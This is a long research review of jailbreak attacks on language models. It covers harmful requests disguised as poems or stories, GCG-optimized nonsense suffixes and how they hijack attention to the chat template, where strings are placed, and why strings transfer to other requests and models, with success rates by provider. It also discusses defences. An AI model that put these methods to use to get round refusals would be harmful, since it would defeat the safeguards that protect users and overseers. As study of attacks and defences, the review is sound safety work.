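Sun and colleagues measured only the probabilities of the opening phrases, so their result can't show where in the model the change occurs. A direct test would be to run many requests in plain and spread-out form and record the harm and refusal signals at every layer. If timing is the cause, the harm signal in the spread-out version should reach its normal strength at a later layer, and copying it into an earlier layer should restore the refusal. If the signal stays weak throughout, the model has failed to recognize the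 harm. None of the studies above included this test on a large set of spread-out requests.

### Harmful requests in verse

Poems can also make a model piece a request together, because imagery replaces the literal terms. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine providers, with one try per prompt. They wrote 20 poems by hand in English and Italian, each ending in an explicit instruction. They also had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts from a public safety benchmark into verse, so they could compare each poem with its prose original.

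The hand-written poems got unsafe answers 62% of the time. The converted poems did so 43% of the time, compared with 8% for the prose originals. In the table, the figures for hand-written poems are simple averages over each provider's models.

| Provider | Prose originals | Converted poems | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 87% |
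| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 75% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 70% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 30% |

The converted poems are the better evidence because they have a prose baseline. The team gives no prose rates for the 20 hand-written poems and labels them the "top 20" in one table, so it may have selected the most successful ones. Verse raised success rates about fivefold on average, and the increase of up to 18 times reported in the abstract is an extreme case.

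The effect was also not universal, despite the paper's title. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the converted poems and 2.3% of the prose prompts, so verse made it slightly safer. For the hand-written poems, the text gives 45–55% for the Claude models, but the results table gives 10–45%.

Three open models judged every answer by majority vote, and people settled unclear cases. Five people also labelled a sample of 600 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report that these labels agreed strongly with the model judges'. But an answer counted as unsafe if it gave usable instructions or willingly engaged with a harmful request, so the rates don't measure how often models gave full harmful answers. The team calls its rates a likely lower bound because it judged conservatively, although it notes that model judges tend to label too many answers unsafe.

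OpenAI's GPT-5 family fits the prediction that stronger models are more exposed to requests they have to piece together. The rate for converted poems was 1.5% for GPT-5 nano, 3.7% for GPT-5 mini and 6.1% for GPT-5. The team suggests that small models may fail to decode the metaphors or may refuse whenever a prompt is unusual. In Google's Gemini 2.5 family, however, the rates for all three sizes were between 64% and 67%, and the provider mattered far more than model size.

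### Form, metaphor or hidden intent

A poem differs from a plain request in its form, its imagery and how openly it states its purpose, and each of these could affect refusal. To test form alone, researchers could write a request in verse but keep its explicit terms. They could test metaphor with ordinary prose that uses the poem's imagery, and hidden intent with prose that is literal but vague. All versions should be similar in length and ask for the same thing. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the components of verse.

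Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, tried to separate them on one model, Qwen3-14B. The team, which overlaps with the first one, used 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts. They removed features such as rhyme from poems that had produced unsafe answers, and added the same features to prose that the model had refused. Removing rhyme moved five of the 30 poems toward refusal, and adding it made seven of the 30 prose prompts succeed. In all seven, however, the team had to replace explicit terms with synonyms to make the lines rhyme.

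Sorokoletova and colleagues then tested vocabulary directly. The outcomes changed when they put the explicit terms back into the poems and took them out of the prose, but not when they substituted fairly neutral words. They conclude that no single poetic device is decisive and that many irregularities add up. The results fit the idea that losing explicit wording matters more than rhyme, but 30 pairs and one model are too few to rank the causes reliably.

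The way the team made its larger set of poems also makes it hard to separate the effect of poetic form from other causes. According to the appendix, the team instructed the converting model to mask the original request and ask for practical guidance, so the poems could differ from the originals in content and in how openly they made the request, as well as in form. The poems were also 3.3 times as long on average.

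The team also trained classifiers on the model's attention during the first 50 tokens of each answer. One distinguished poems from prose with 98.5% accuracy, while another predicted whether an answer would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. According to the paper, the model processes poetic style largely separately from harmful content. But the second classifier predicted the answer's safety, not whether the model had recognized the harm. Zhao and colleagues' test would measure that recognition better.

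Concealment can't be the only cause, because a hint of poetic style has some effect even when the request is stated openly. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports that adding one style word to an otherwise unchanged request can make refusal less likely, and some of the effective words are associated with poetry.

### Stories and other disguises

*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) noted that the poetry study had not yet passed peer review. The main follow-ups come from the same group, Icaro Lab, so they aren't independent replications.

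In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in short stories and asked 26 models to analyze the plots. They report unsafe answers in 71.3% of cases for 40 stories, but several of their tables give the same figure for only the ten most successful stories. Model size had no substantial effect with the stories, unlike with the converted poems. The team thinks unfamiliar style and competing objectives both contribute, because analyzing a story looks like a legitimate task.

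In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite harmful prompts in five literary or scholarly styles, none of them verse. One style scattered the harmful intent through a text that the model being tested had to interpret. Across 31 models, the success rate was 3.84% for the original prompts and about 55% for the rewritten ones. Rates for the five styles ranged from 36.8% to 64.7%, and the scattered style fell between these extremes.

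A provider's models could do well against verse and still do badly against these disguises. OpenAI's models gave unsafe answers to 8.7% of the converted poems but to about 42% of the rewritten prompts. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate of any provider on the rewritten prompts, at 16.7%. The two studies used different sets of models, so these figures don't directly measure how much harder the new prompts were. Every rewritten prompt also set the model an analytical task, and Galisai and colleagues didn't test the same tasks with the harmful request stated openly. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of scattering the meaning from the effect of adding a task.

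## Optimized nonsense strings and the model's attention

Unlike a poem or a story, an optimized suffix leaves the harmful request in plain words, so it has to work through its effect inside the model.

### What the search rewards

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made optimized nonsense strings widely known. Its method, called GCG, automatically searches for a string that makes a model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request. For a model trained to refuse baking questions, that opening might be "Sure, here is how to bake sourdough". The search targets only the opening, because the team expected the rest of the answer to follow from it.

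They chose this aim because two simpler ones have flaws. A string optimized to make one complete harmful answer more likely would suit only that request, and the request has many other possible answers. A string optimized only for an agreeable first word could succeed by changing the subject and asking for a joke, since the model would agree to that.

Earlier automatic searches had mostly failed on chat models. Text is harder to adjust than an image because a program can't change a word slightly, the way it can brighten a pixel. The new search got harmful answers from Vicuna, a weakly protected open model, for 99 of 100 requests.

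The search for a suffix scores strings only by their effect on the opening of the model's answer, so it doesn't reward readability. *Snare* (2026), a paper about a defence, describes a suffix as a token sequence "not constrained by natural-language coherence". Llama-3-8B has more than 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so even ten tokens can form over 10^50 different strings. Hardly any of them would make sense to a person, so the search will almost never end on a readable one.

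Most of the string does contribute to the effect, however. In *Mask-GCG*, Mu, Ying and colleagues (2025) estimated the importance of each token in strings optimized against three older models and classed about 83% of the tokens as high-impact. From strings of 30 tokens, they could remove 7.5% on average (about two tokens) without weakening the string, and 40% in the most extreme case. Punctuation and small grammatical words tended to matter less than words with a clear meaning, so the strings may not be as meaningless to the model as they look. The test covered only 50 requests and used keyword matching.

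### How information passes between tokens

Information moves from one token to another only through attention heads. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the last token of the chat template, so everything it uses from the request must reach that token through attention.

A head computes a score for each token it can draw on. It turns these scores into weights the same way the software turns word scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. It then combines information from the tokens in proportion to their weights. Because the weights add up to 1, a new token with a high score lowers the weight of every other token. Suppose a request to bake bread and a harmless addition each count as one token, with scores of 2 and 0. The request then gets 88% of the weight. If the addition has a score of 3 instead, the request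 gets only 27%, although its own score is the same.

Like a prefilled opening, a string placed after the request can change only the information that reaches later tokens, not the activations at the request's own tokens.

Arditi and colleagues tested a single nonsense string on Qwen 1.8B and examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended mostly to the request. With the string added, their attention shifted to the string and they contributed far less to refusal.

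Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, found a similar shift in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each attention head, they divided the attention on the request with the added text by the attention on it without that text. In Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. It started below 1 because any extra text takes some of the attention. The ratio also fell in two other kinds of jailbreak, one that rewrites a readable prompt around the request and one that fills the prompt with examples. These measurements show that attention falls as attacks become more successful, but they don't establish that the fall causes the success.

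### Cutting and restoring the path

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested the cause by intervening in the model. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and repeated some tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma, they combined 1,200 optimized strings, many of them from intermediate stages of the same searches, with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark graded the answers from 0 to 1. They counted grades of at least 0.65 as successes and grades of at most 0.35 as failures.

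The team sampled 1,000 successful prompts and blocked attention from the nonsense string to one later part of the text at a time, in every layer. When they blocked the path to the template tokens just before the reply, nearly all the attacks failed. Blocking other paths, such as the one to the opening words of the reply, stopped an attack only occasionally.

With the path cut, nearly all the attacks still failed when the team forced replies to start with spaces, punctuation or an agreeable word. The team checked this because a reply's first word depends on the last template token, so cutting the path might have removed only the agreeable opening.

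The reverse experiment used 300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair contained the same harmful request, but one had succeeded and the other, which had a random string or an ineffective optimized one, had failed. The team copied the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed run, and most of the failed prompts then got harmful answers. Also copying the output at the first few tokens of the reply increased that number only slightly.

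Ben-Tov and colleagues conclude that the path from the string to the template tokens is necessary for these attacks and mostly sufficient. The evidence for sufficiency is weaker, because the copied output contained everything that attention had brought to the template tokens, including information from the request. The experiment shows that the state of those tokens is usually enough to produce a harmful answer, but not how much of that state came from the string and how much from the request.

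### The dominance score

Attention weights don't fully measure influence, because a token can have a high weight and still add very little if the numbers it supplies are small. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what each part of the prompt adds. At each layer, attention adds a list of numbers to the activations of the last template token, and this list is the sum of contributions from the individual tokens. If *c* is the contribution of one part of the prompt and *t* is the total, then:

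dominance = (*c* · *t*) / (*t* · *t*)

The dot means that numbers in the same positions are multiplied and the results added up. A token's score is its part's share of the total, and the scores of all tokens add up to 1. A part that opposes the total has a negative score.

In an invented example, each contribution has only two numbers and the prompt consists of a baking request and an added string.

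| Added string | From the request | From the string | Total | Request's share | String's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | (4, 1) | (1, −1) | (5, 0) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Optimized | (1, 1) | (−1, 4) | (0, 5) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the first row, the request's share is (4 × 5 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 5 + 0 × 0), or 20/25. With the optimized string, its share is only 1/5. The total is as large as before but points in another direction. If the first number led to refusal, the refusal signal would have disappeared.

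Ben-Tov and colleagues compared optimized strings with five other kinds of text added to 30 harmful requests. The others were random words or characters, irrelevant facts, style instructions, insistent demands for a harmless opening, and insistent demands to comply. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the optimized strings had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other texts. The request's share was much smaller than usual, especially when the attack succeeded. In one example, its share began to fall after layer 7, and the string became dominant after layer 15. The team calls this hijacking. Optimized strings also had unusually high dominance when the requests were harmless, so the effect doesn't depend on the request being harmful.

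Most strings worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Strings with more dominance tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation between a string's dominance and the share of requests it worked on was 0.55 across 350 strings on Gemma (at layer 20) and 0.62 across 100 strings on Qwen (at layer 21). The correlation persisted in Gemma when the analysis included only prompts that the model had refused, so dominance isn't just a by-product of a harmful answer.

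The team chose the layers with the highest correlations. In Gemma, it chose the layer using ten requests and got similar values with twenty others, but it used the same strings both times. Even if accurate, a correlation of 0.55 leaves much of the difference between strings unexplained.

### Strings that help after the first word

Optimized strings can do more than produce an agreeable opening. Ben-Tov and colleagues prefilled such an opening and added either an optimized string or plain filler to the request. Even with the opening already in place, many of the optimized strings produced more harmful answers than the filler did. For most strings, blocking the path from the string to the template tokens stopped more than 60% of the attacks that had succeeded with prefilling.

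The string therefore affects more than the first word, although the search rewarded only the reply's opening. One likely reason is that the model can draw on the template tokens again at every later word, so any change the string made to the activations there can keep affecting the reply.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* suggests that the harm signal can still affect the outcome after the reply has begun, and that change might remove this effect. A strong prefilled opening usually overrides the harm signal, but after a weaker one, Qwen2.5-1.5B still refused 41 of 70 harmful requests. When one refused and one answered request were picked at random, the refused one had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer.

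The harm signal triggers refusals mainly near the start of a reply. When the researcher strengthened the harm direction during the first half of a short reply, the model refused 42% of the requests despite a strong agreeable opening. Strengthening it during the second half restored only 6% of refusals, even at double the strength. An optimized string that keeps the request from influencing the template tokens might therefore remove a signal that would otherwise stop the reply after a few words. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring the harm signal with a string and a prefilled opening together.

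### Weakening the strongest links

If the attacks depend on unusually strong attention to the string, weakening that attention should stop them. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced the strongest 1% to a tenth of their strength. The method requires no further training and no identification of the suspicious part of the message. The table shows the share of attack prompts that got a harmful answer, the model's win rate against an older model on ordinary instructions, and its score on a general knowledge test.

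| Model | Attack success, before | After | Win rate, before | After | Knowledge, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | 65.6% | 63.4% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 34.2% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | 54.3% | 52.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

Every model starts at the same success rate because the team built each set of 1,500 prompts so that 60% would succeed. The rates therefore don't measure how often such strings work in general. The repair cut the success rate by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, not the 2.5 to 10 given in the paper's text, and the models lost little of their usefulness.

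This is further evidence that strong attention links help cause the harmful answers. The defence needs harder tests, because the team used existing strings, not new ones optimized against the protected model. The team also didn't report how often the protected models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, a test on which several other repairs did badly.

Hu and colleagues propose instead dividing all the attention scores by a number below 1, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens. They report that this defended four models against several kinds of jailbreak while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. But it doesn't always return attention to the request. In the earlier example, where the request scored 2 and the string 3, dividing by 0.5 gives scores of 4 and 6, and the request's weight falls from 27% to 12%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that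 the attack would then fail anyway, because a model that gives the request too little attention can't answer it. So a drop in harmful answers doesn't prove that the model has recognized the harm again.

### Crowding out or cancelling

A string could weaken refusal by crowding out the request, so that less information about harm reaches the template tokens. It could also add a signal that cancels refusal. The dominance score can't distinguish these effects because it measures only the size of a contribution, not its meaning. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave that question, and the role of components other than attention, to later work.

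In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found signs of cancelling in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They measured how much each attention head contributed to the refusal direction when a model refused a harmful request and when it answered the same request after a jailbreak. About twenty heads in each model, mostly in the first four layers, contributed much less under attack. Nearly as many heads, mostly in the middle layers, contributed more.

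The team then traced these contributions back to individual tokens. The tokens of the original request had similar effects on both groups of heads. The jailbreak text pushed the early heads about 1.5 standard deviations away from refusal and the middle ones about as far toward it. The team had sorted the heads by whether their contribution fell or rose, so opposite results for the two groups were expected. But the sorting didn't determine which tokens would be responsible. If the jailbreak text had only crowded out the request, the change should have come from the request's tokens contributing less.

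To test whether the early heads matter, Yin and colleagues subtracted part of the refusal signal from eight of them while the models read plain harmful requests. The share of harmful answers rose from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Doing the same to about twenty random heads raised it to only 4.0% in Llama-3 and 10.2% in Llama-2. Losing the signal from a few early heads is therefore enough to prevent most refusals, though they don't claim that real attacks work only this way.

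The sample mixed optimized strings with three other kinds of jailbreak, so the result may not apply to nonsense strings in particular. The sample was also small. Of roughly 10,000 attack prompts, only 176 for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2 got an answer to a request the model had otherwise refused.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also suggests that direction matters. It reports that how far an optimized string pushes activations away from the refusal direction was the property most strongly linked to the string's success beyond its original target. Crowding out and cancelling can also happen together. In the invented example, the optimized string reduced the request's contribution to the first number from 4 to 1, and the string's own contribution of −1 cancelled the remaining 1.

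### Small models and one search method

Ben-Tov and colleagues' strings all came from one search method, so strong dominance might be a feature of that method rather than of nonsense strings in general. Not every jailbreak needs strong dominance, since the insistent demands to comply in their comparison are a known type of jailbreak and had much less of it than the optimized strings.

Yeo and colleagues couldn't get the method to work on Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B, two of the three models in Ben-Tov and colleagues' study, but the two results may conflict less than they seem to. When Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the standard search on single requests, the resulting strings worked on an average of 11.2% of all test requests for Gemma and 2.1% for Llama. A team that tried only a few strings could easily have seen almost no successes. The study of hijacking draws on a large collection that includes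 unusually strong strings, so it explains how successful strings work, and these are rare for Llama.

Larger models seem harder to attack this way. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded less often as model size increased across three models with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters. However, the models came from different companies and differed in more than size. The paper also found that checking only the opening of an answer greatly overstated success. This is a particular risk with these strings because the search directly optimizes them to produce a chosen opening.

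Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, likewise found that smaller models remained vulnerable to both ordinary optimized strings and strings optimized against the refusal direction, while larger models resisted both. But their computing budget was limited, so a longer search might still find strings that work on the larger models.

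## Where the string sits, and why it works on other requests and models

Most researchers put an optimized string at the end of the request, just before the template tokens through which it affects the reply. If strings worked only there, any explanation of why they work would have to include their position. Strings also often work on requests and models that the search never used, which is puzzling because a string that exploited a quirk of one request should fail on others.

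### Strings before the request

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, compared strings optimized to go before a request with strings optimized to go after it. They tested 100 harmful requests on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and GPT-4 judged the answers. They also tried each finished string at the opposite end of the request and counted the attack as a success if either position worked.

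| Model | Made for the front, used there | Used at either end | Made for the end, used there | Used at either end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither position was better on every model. On Qwen2.5, strings at the front reached a rate of 60%, compared with 45% at the end. On Mistral, the end worked better. A safety test that tries only one position therefore understates the risk for some models.

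Moving a finished string to the other end of the request mattered less. It added 16 points for one set of Vicuna strings and 9 for one set of Mistral strings, but at most 6 in the other eight cases. These comparisons gave each request two tries instead of one, so part of the gain may come from the extra try.

The end of a request may not be a particularly good place for the string. In a pilot experiment on Llama-2-7B, *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared every possible position in 50 harmful requests and found that the end was never the best. The experiment measured how likely the string made an agreeable opening, not whether a harmful answer followed. The result is also less striking than it sounds, because if each request had 15 equally good positions, the end would come first in only about three of the 50.

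### What position means for the template explanation

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that optimized suffixes work mainly through the template tokens just before the reply. A string at the front of the prompt could also work this way, because the template tokens can draw on any earlier part of the prompt. Unlike a suffix, it can also change the activations at the words of the request itself.

Eddoubi and colleagues found some evidence for this second route when they measured attention in successful attacks. With the string at the end, the opening words of Llama-2's reply attended heavily to it in the later layers. With the string at the front, those words attended mostly to the request in most layers, and more to the string only in the early ones. The other models showed the same trend. The string may therefore have changed how the model represented the request, and the reply may then have drawn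 on that altered representation.

The measurement doesn't test the template explanation directly, because it covers attention from the reply's opening words, not from the template tokens. A better test would separately block the path from the string to the request and the path from the string to the template tokens, then check which block restores the refusal. If blocking the path to the request restored the refusal, strings at the front might be keeping the model from recognizing the harm.

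### What successful strings have in common

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues studied why a string made for one request also works on others. They made 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four models, then tried every string on the 99 requests it wasn't made for, which gave 990,000 string-request pairs per model. A language model judged the answers, and a human checker agreed with it on 98.65% of a sample of 2,000.

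Some strings failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. The number of strings that drew a harmful answer also varied by request, from many to hardly any.

The team measured three properties of each pair. Let *x* be the activation at the end of the plain request, *y* the activation when the string is added after the request, and *u* the refusal direction, scaled to length 1.

alignment with refusal = *x* · *u*

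push away from refusal = *x* · *u* − *y* · *u*

sideways shift = length of the part of (*y* − *x*) that is perpendicular to *u*

Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the refusal direction lies along the first. If a baking request gives (6, 3) and adding the string changes it to (2, 6), the alignment is 6, the push is 4 and the sideways shift is 3.

The next table shows how strongly each property was associated with success in a statistical model that included all three. A positive number means that more of the property was associated with more success.

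| Property | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with refusal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Sideways shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Raising *e* to the power of a number in the table gives the factor by which the odds of success change when that property rises by one standard deviation and the others are average. A larger push multiplied the odds by about 21 for Qwen and about 3 for Llama-3.2. The size of the push was the only property with a clear positive link to success in all four models. Requests that were more aligned with refusal were harder to attack, although the link for Llama-3.2 could be due to chance. A larger sideways shift was linked to more success in every model when the team analyzed it alone, but in the joint analysis the link was positive in some models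 and negative in others.

Together, the properties accounted for 69% of the variation in success for Qwen, 59% for Llama-2 and 50% for Vicuna, but only 19% for Llama-3.2.

Refusal depends heavily on this direction, so a strong link between push and success is not surprising. The push describes what a successful string does inside the model, but it doesn't explain why that particular sequence of tokens does it.

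The team also ran two experiments to test whether changing these properties affects success. When Vicuna reworded the requests, the versions more aligned with refusal were harder to attack, but the correlations were weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama-3.2). Selecting strings partly for a larger push raised the success rate on Llama-3.2 from 1.4% to at most 2.1%, but giving the push too much weight lowered the rate. The push therefore seems to matter, but increasing it is far from enough to make a string work on most requests.

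### How little the subject of the request matters

The similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicts whether a string made for one will work on the other. The same team measured this similarity in two ways, from the model's own activations and with a separate program for comparing sentences. Higher similarity went with more success in every model, but it explained only between 0% and 4.8% of the variation. With 990,000 pairs, even a negligible link can be statistically significant.

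This makes it unlikely that most strings work by changing the meaning of a particular request. They seem to affect requests in general, as a style instruction would.

*AnchorRep* (2026), a paper about a defence, reports that strings that fit their original request poorly succeeded on other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for strings that fit it well. The proposed explanation is that heavily optimized strings become too specialized, because they rely on the exact wording of one request and lose that advantage on others.

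### Transfer between models

Success varies much more when the strings are used on other models. Eddoubi and colleagues tried the strings from each of their five models on the other four, placing them at the start or the end of the request. The strings drew harmful answers to 52–73% of the requests to Vicuna, 31–59% of those to Mistral and 12–28% of those to DeepSeek, depending on which model they came from. The rates were at most 5% for Qwen2.5 and 1% for Llama-2.

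Weak protection probably explains much of Vicuna's result, since other tests found that it answers about a quarter of harmful requests with no string. Weak protection can't explain the result for Qwen2.5, which gave harmful answers to about half of the requests with strings found by searching on Qwen2.5 itself, but almost never with strings from other models.

Ball and colleagues found that strings made on Llama-3.2 worked better on Qwen than strings made on Qwen worked on Llama-3.2. When strings moved from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, the push away from refusal correlated with success. In the other direction, there were too few successes to find any pattern.

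Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, propose that jailbreaks carry over between models that represent text in similar ways. They tested 20 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 33 kinds of jailbreak, most of which were not nonsense strings. To compare two models, they took 10,000 harmless prompts and listed the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt in each model's activations:

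similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models / neighbour pairs found in either

If one model places a bread prompt nearest to prompts about pizza, cake and soup, and another places it nearest to prompts about pizza, cake and salad, they share two of the four different neighbours in total, so the similarity for that prompt is 0.5.

For each pair of models, the team checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models, though it was sometimes good for dissimilar ones too. Similar models often come from the same company and share training data, so they may also have had similar safety training, which could explain the result.

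The team therefore made models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. In one pair, the similarity of their representations rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated, and so did newly optimized strings. This is better evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer, although imitation can also change other things, such as how a model tends to open its replies.

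Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text as well as gaps in safety training, and they recommend safeguards outside the model. *AnchorRep* takes nearly the opposite view, describing the wide reach of jailbreak strings as "an artifact of insufficient safety training". It bases this on its defence, which changes a model's internal representations through training and cut the strings' success rate on other requests from 51.3% to 1.8%.

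Similarly, *Snare* reports that strings made on a model stopped working entirely after a defence added a small set of trained weights to that model. These results show that the vulnerability isn't a fixed property of a model's architecture. But both defences were designed to stop such strings, so the results don't show that ordinary safety training would remove the vulnerability.

### Features or accidents

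A nonsense string could work because its tokens happen to disrupt the model in a way its training didn't prepare it for. It could also carry something the model learned from ordinary text, such as a response style, that people can't see in the tokens. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier because it relies on real patterns in its training images that people don't notice.

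Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that separated harmfulness from refusal, tested the idea on language models in *Unleashing the Unseen*. They took 1,000 harmless prompts and had a model rewrite the answers as poems or as numbered points. For each style, they then made a single string that led a model to answer other harmless prompts in that style. Neither set contained harmful examples.

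Each string had two versions, one made of real tokens and the other a list of numbers fed directly into the model, which no chatbot user could type. The table shows how often each string produced the intended style on harmless prompts and how often it drew harmful answers to 520 harmful requests.

| String | Llama-2-7B, style | Llama-2-7B, harmful | Mistral-7B, style | Mistral-7B, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
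| Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 0.0% | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Numbered points, tokens | 87.0% | 67.8% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| Poem, direct numbers | 96.4% | 3.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% |
| Numbered points, direct numbers | 98.4% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

The numbered-points result on Llama-2 is the best evidence that a harmless feature can defeat refusal. Nobody had selected that string for producing harmful answers, yet it produced them for two thirds of the requests. The Mistral results are harder to interpret, because Li and colleagues found that a Mistral model of the same size complied with nearly half of plain harmful requests.

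The team also tried the reverse, making strings from harmful examples and testing them on harmless prompts. One string made the model write health tips as a program in BASIC, an old computer language, and another made it repeat itself. Each produced its style on 54% to 63% of harmless prompts and drew harmful answers to about 90% of harmful requests. If these strings were just meaningless disruption, we would not expect them to produce such consistent styles.

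The same idea applies to further training. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, at first gave harmful answers to none of the test requests. The rate was 0.5% after training on 1,000 ordinary harmless examples, 4.9% after training on harmless answers written as poems, and 72.7% after training on harmless answers written in numbered points. This shows that learning a harmless style can override refusal, though training a model is very different from adding a string to a prompt.

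### Objections to the feature view

Conveying a style well isn't enough to draw harmful answers. On Llama-2, the poem string produced its style about as well as the string for numbered points did, but it drew no harmful answers. The string for numbered points might succeed simply by making a number likely as the first token of the reply, as Lin and colleagues suggest a trailing space does. A plain instruction to answer in numbered points would be a useful control. If the model followed it on harmless prompts but still refused harmful ones, the string must do more than convey the style.

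Many strings also have no recognizable feature. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such strings may contain features people can't identify, which is possible but makes the claim hard to disprove. One string associated with storytelling drew harmful answers from Llama-2 for 93.5% of harmful requests, but it produced stories for less than 30% of harmless prompts, so storytelling can hardly account for most of its success.

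The team's measure of a string's influence doesn't settle the question either. They correlated the final activations for the combined prompt with those for the string alone and the request alone. For the BASIC string, the correlations were 0.83 with the string and 0.17 with the request, and the team concludes that the string dominates the response. However, these activations determine the next token, so two prompts that lead to the same opening may have similar activations whatever the cause. Blocking or copying activations, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

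The two views can also both be right. A string may carry a real style and still succeed only because safety training included few examples of refusing when that style was present. The feature view has one clear advantage. It explains why the subject of the original request matters so little, since a tendency to answer in numbered points can apply to any subject. It is still uncertain how many nonsense strings work this way.

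### Prompts with no readable request

All of these strings accompany a request that the model can read. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) removes the request. For example, a model trained to refuse baking questions would receive only a run of word fragments and symbols, and would reply, "Sure, here is how to bake sourdough", followed by a recipe.

One study tested four open models with about 7 billion parameters, inside their normal chat templates. For each of 50 harmful subjects, an automated search looked for a 100-token message that would make the model begin its reply with a chosen opening. The search succeeded for 52% of the subjects on Gemma, 62% on Llama-2, 64% on Qwen2.5 and 90% on Mistral. It counted as a success only if a judge model gave the reply top marks for both harmfulness and relevance to the opening.

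These rates are not comparable with the success rate of a single prompt, because the judge rated replies from throughout each search and the team kept the best one. Successful searches needed about 18,000 to 49,000 evaluations on average, depending on the model. Rando and Vaiter conclude that the task is harder than adding a string to a readable request, so the meaning of the request normally contributes much to the attack's success.

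They call the messages "natural backdoors", meaning hidden triggers that arose in training without anyone planting them. Their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to the model:

perplexity = *e*^(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The successful messages had far higher perplexity than ordinary text, which suggests that a filter could detect them. But high perplexity is weak evidence about their origin, because almost any random run of 100 tokens would also be highly improbable. The result fits equally well with the messages working by accident and the search happening to find them.

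The experiment shows that a model can give a harmful answer to a message in which no person could find a request. The search aimed for an answer that opens by naming the subject, and that opening then supplies the subject for the rest, much as a prefilled one would. In this case, the model may understand the task only after it has begun to answer.

The messages might also convey the subject in a form that people can't read. Researchers could test this by asking the model what a message is about, or by measuring its internal harm signal before the reply begins. If the model couldn't name the subject and the signal was weak, the meaning would be coming from the reply's opening, and the model would have had no harmful request to recognize when it chose its first word.

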